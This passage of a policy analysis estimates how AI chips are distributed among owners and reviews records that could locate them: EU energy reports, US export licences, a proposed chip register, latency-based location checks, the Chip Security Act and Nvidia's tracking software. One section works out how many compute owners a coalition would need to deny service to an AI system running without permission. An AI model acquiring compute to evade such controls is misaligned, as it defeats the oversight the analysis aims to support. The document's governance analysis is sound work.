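Repetition by other organisations can make one estimate look like several. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, state that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on US soil in May 2025. Their source is Epoch AI's site data, from the same project that produced the 75% estimate by Pilz and colleagues. The 75% is a share of computing power, not of the number of clusters. The Federal Reserve's figures on AI clusters also come from Epoch AI. A reader who found all three might reasonably mistake the Carnegie and Federal Reserve figures for independent confirmation of Epoch AI's estimate.

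The components dataset offers a somewhat better check on sales. Epoch AI uses its estimates of chips sold to work out how much high-bandwidth memory the main designers needed, and compares that with the world's supply. Its annual results agree with those of several outside analysts, including JP Morgan and TrendForce. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of memory that went to other buyers rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before new US export controls. If the sales estimates had been far too high, much less memory would have been left to stockpile. But the check is too imprecise to detect an error of 10%, and the outside analysts may have started from some of the same company statements.

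### How many owners would have to cooperate?

The small hosts make little difference to the world total, but they can decide how many organisations an agreement has to include. Suppose a group of governments wants the owners of 90% of the world's AI computing power to refuse service to an AI system running without permission. The number of owners it needs beyond the largest ones is:

owners needed = (target share − share already covered) ÷ average share of each further owner

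The five hyperscalers would cover 71%, which leaves 19 percentage points.

| Target | Points still needed | Further owners with 0.5% each | Further owners with 0.05% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 18 | 180 |
| 90% | 19 | 38 | 380 |
| 95% | 24 | 48 | 480 |

An owner with 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025 had about 100,000 H100e, somewhat fewer than Tesla. One with 0.05% had about 10,000. No public source shows which size is closer to the average, so it could take 38 further owners of the larger size or 380 of the smaller to make up the group's total.

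Errors in the hyperscalers' share matter much less. Epoch AI notes that the 71% leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, and it also leaves out those of several other companies. If the missing chips make up 10% of the true total, the hyperscalers' share could be anywhere from 64% (if they own none of them) to 74% (if they own them all). The group would then need between 32 and 52 further owners of the larger size, or between 320 and 520 of the smaller. It might need more than that now, because the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue fell during 2026.

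Adding the next two owners, CoreWeave and xAI, would bring the total to 78%. The group would then need 24 more owners with 0.5% each, or 240 with 0.05%. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it has more computing power than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined. If that is right, those 15 average less than 0.3% each, and adding all of them would bring the total to no more than about 82%. An average of 0.5% is therefore probably too high for US and European neoclouds. The estimate doesn't cover Asian cloud companies, state-backed projects or firms that buy chips for their own use, some of which may be larger.

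The 90% target could be impossible to reach without any Chinese owners. If China has about 9% of the world's computing power, the group would need practically every owner everywhere else. If China has 13%, the group could reach at most 87%. Even an agreement that covered 90% would leave out about 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Companies also don't rent out all the computing power they own. Meta owns about 11% of the world total but, as Epoch AI noted in early 2026, has no cloud division. Signing up Meta would bring the group much closer to its target without reducing the supply for rent. Large customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use much of the capacity at cloud companies.

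King estimates that at most about 9 million H100e are available to rent, less than half of the total sold by the end of 2025. An owner with 10,000 H100e, all for rent, would have 0.05% of the world total but at least 0.11% of the rental market. If the group wanted to stop an AI system from renting chips, that owner would matter more than its share of ownership suggests.

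## Which new records would show where the chips are?

Today's public sources weren't designed to locate chips, so they can't show whether smaller owners have 10,000 H100e each or 100,000. Governments and Nvidia are starting to collect records that could replace some of the guesswork. Most of these records cover only one region or only chips outside the United States. The table shows the status of these records on 9 December 2026.

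| Record | Status | What it would show | From what size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centre reports | In force | Energy use and computing equipment of a site | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Chip models, tenants, sites that don't reply |
| US export licences | In force | Approved buyer, destination and quantity | Any controlled chip that needs a licence | Chips in the United States, actual deliveries |
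| US remote-access licences | In force since November 2026 | Computing power rented to Chinese companies abroad | About 760 H100e | Smaller rentals, all other customers |
| Register of chips | Proposed | Owner and site of each chip | One chip | Chips sold before it starts |
| Chip Security Act (US) | Before Congress | Whether an exported chip is where it should be | One chip | Chips in the United States |
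| Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia's software) | In use, soon compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States | Identity and location of each GPU | One GPU | Most US hosts, owners that don't rent out chips, other designers' chips |

### Energy reports from data centres

The EU already makes data centres report every year under its Energy Efficiency Directive. Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* describes the directive as a way to help policymakers understand environmental impacts, so it wasn't designed to count chips. According to the industry association EUDCA, the reports cover energy and sustainability, computing equipment, and data traffic. Operators had to submit their 2023 figures by 15 September 2024, and each later year's figures are due by the following 15 May.

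Operators must report on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, according to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*. This threshold is low for AI, so a small host with its own building would often have to report. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU, 500 kilowatts could run about 340 H100s. The same power could instead run about 240 B200s, which have the computing power of 600 H100s.

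A small host that rents space would not have to report, because the duty falls on the building's operator. The operator may not know much about its tenants' machines. After an industry meeting in 2024, a board member of EUDCA said it was still unclear whether operators would be liable if customers didn't pass on their IT data.

About 770 data centres reported in the first round, roughly 36% of those that should have, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Green Web Foundation says the response was especially poor in smaller countries and in Ireland, though it had to estimate the number of replies from each country by reading percentages off a chart. The 36% is a share of sites, so if large operators were more likely to reply, the reports cover more than 36% of the computing power. The number of replies isn't enough to work out how much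 more.

Some replies were incomplete. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data. The rules partly allowed for this because operators could leave out 2023 figures that they had no system for collecting, according to the Uptime Institute.

Even a full set of replies to the form would show a site's power but not its accelerators. The simplest remedy would be to add two questions, about the number and models of accelerators. Changes to the form are already under discussion, and the industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) has commented on one set of recommendations. But the follow-up work the European Commission describes, a rating scheme and minimum performance standards, is about efficiency.

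A US energy survey would have the same weakness, and one attempt at a compulsory survey has failed. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. The industry sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A voluntary survey would be easier to defend in court, but the hosts nobody knows about would be the least likely to answer.

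### What governments learn from export licences

Officials who issue export licences know more than the public because applications name the buyer, destination and quantity, and US law generally keeps them confidential. These officials should soon also have details of planned shipments to Malaysia and the four other countries covered by November's licensing rule. Outside estimates for those five countries are weak.

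A licence shows that a sale was permitted, not that the chips were delivered. The US government now considers some sales to China case by case, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, and has approved large numbers of chips. But Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Officials could learn which licences led to deliveries by matching each one to a delivery record or a site visit.

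Another new rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the threshold. A data centre abroad needs a US licence if it supplies companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. The article doesn't define the points, but US export rules normally calculate them like this:

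processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 has about 15,800 points (1,979 × 8), so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

These licences could replace much of the guesswork in ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies rent abroad. The public would benefit only if the Commerce Department published totals.

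Nvidia may soon hold a similar record. Faisal relays a report in The Information that the company now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Unlike energy reports, such lists would identify users, but they would remain private.

None of these licensing records covers chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

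### A register of chips

A register would list every accelerator by serial number, with its owner and site. The designer would make the first entry when it sold the chip, and each owner would update the entry after moving or reselling the chip. In 2023, Grunewald and other researchers recommended a register for exported chips.

The first entries would be the easy part, because a handful of designers sell nearly all accelerators. Later entries would depend on thousands of owners. A register would also start out empty, although fast growth would make this less of a problem than it sounds. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the share of computing power that a register of new sales would cover after *t* years is:

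share covered = 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^*t*

That gives 60% after one year and 84% after two. The share of chips would be lower, because new chips are more powerful than old ones. Small hosts would probably be overrepresented among the missing owners, since they have more reason to buy second-hand.

### How a location check works

Licences and registers depend on what people declare, while a location check gets evidence from the chip itself. US policymakers increasingly see such checks as a way to detect smuggling, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026).

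A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends back the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number shows that the reply is new. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

Nothing travels through optical fibre faster than about two thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres per second. The delay therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

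maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, but the limit still holds.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China, more than 2,000 kilometres away. But that range also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. If a server in Kuala Lumpur then gets a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres of that city and must be in Malaysia.

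The method is much less useful for identifying the building. Half a millisecond of delay inside the chip's own server widens the circle by 50 kilometres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and the delay doesn't show who is using the chip. Location checks would therefore improve estimates of which countries the chips are in far more than estimates of who hosts them.

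### The Chip Security Act

The best-known proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that House leaders had included it that month in the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

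The Chip Security Act has become less strict since 2025. The original Senate version would have required location checks within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The text approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and also accepts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the choices as inspections, company statements and signals from the chips.

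Signals would show roughly where each chip is, while an inventory would also show how many chips a host has and in which building. If the final law keeps the one-year deadline, the first data may not arrive until late 2027.

The March text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A chip already running in Malaysia would come under it only if its owner passed it on. An August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) also gave licence holders a notification duty. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate bill, licence holders would have to report a chip found somewhere other than the place stated in its licence.

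### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia already has software that does much of what the bill envisages. Nvidia first presented it in 2025 as an optional service for monitoring GPU health. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia says the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, also keeps an inventory and uses cryptography to check each GPU's integrity.

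On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an export compliance requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these companies' records will support audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a claim that cloud companies there must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

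The software covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far. That is around 1.5% of the about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total now. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement or listed the chips it covers. Signed reports are said to work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the 4 million Hoppers.

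### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled that Nvidia's engineers reacted in private discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia didn't confirm his account, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the association's objection hard to sustain, at least for Nvidia's newer chips.

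The financial cost also looks small, because Fleet Intelligence is free. Delay may be a bigger burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian branch complains that customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He would still install the software if it helped them get approval.

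Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips power. Nvidia made a related argument in August 2025, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). But a chip can report its location without having a kill switch, and Nvidia says its tracking software has none, according to Wccftech. Any software that contacts an outside server adds some risk, though data centre operators already accept that risk when they use similar tools to monitor their machines.

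The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds to privacy concerns by saying that checks based on delay don't enable government surveillance. That is right about the basic method, which needs only a signature and a time. But Fleet Intelligence collects more, including data on each machine's health, so whether the checks could enable surveillance depends on which system the Commerce Department accepts.

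Companies also treat their chip counts as trade secrets. A competitor could use a register to work out how much capacity a cloud company has and when it is expanding. A government could keep individual entries confidential and publish only totals by country and size of host. Outsiders couldn't check these totals, but the totals would be better evidence than a residual.

It is harder to judge whether foreign buyers would trust tracked chips. Some might choose Chinese chips over hardware that reports to an American company. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the opposite, because a government that can verify where chips are can safely approve more exports. This argument holds only if approvals become easier. So far, Nvidia's tracking requirement has arrived alongside stricter licensing, and the executive in Martin's article worries about "vilifying an entire region". The defence bill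 would add more restrictions, including a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

### Small hosts and chips already sold

If the private company described earlier keeps its 800 H100s in a shared data centre in Germany, the operator's energy report includes the company's 1.2 megawatts but doesn't have to identify its chips. The company rents nothing out, so Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds doesn't apply. Its chips are too old for signed reports, and the Chip Security Act would apply to them only if they moved. If the data centre is in Ohio, the only record in the table that would have to include the company is a register that covered domestic owners and older chips.

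Location checks are therefore a poor way to find small hosts that already have their chips. They would work best for new chips in foreign neoclouds, where a government that knew of a sale could confirm that the chips were still in the right country.

Data centre operators could provide much more, because they usually charge tenants for power and so know who they are and roughly how much electricity each can use. If operators had to name every tenant with more than 100 kilowatts of AI equipment, the list would include hosts with as few as 70 H100s, regardless of when they bought them. It would still miss machines in offices and university basements, and the EU's 36% response rate suggests that the rule would need enforcement. For new chips, designers and server makers could add the buyer's name at the time of sale, which would also cover hosts that don't use commercial data centres.
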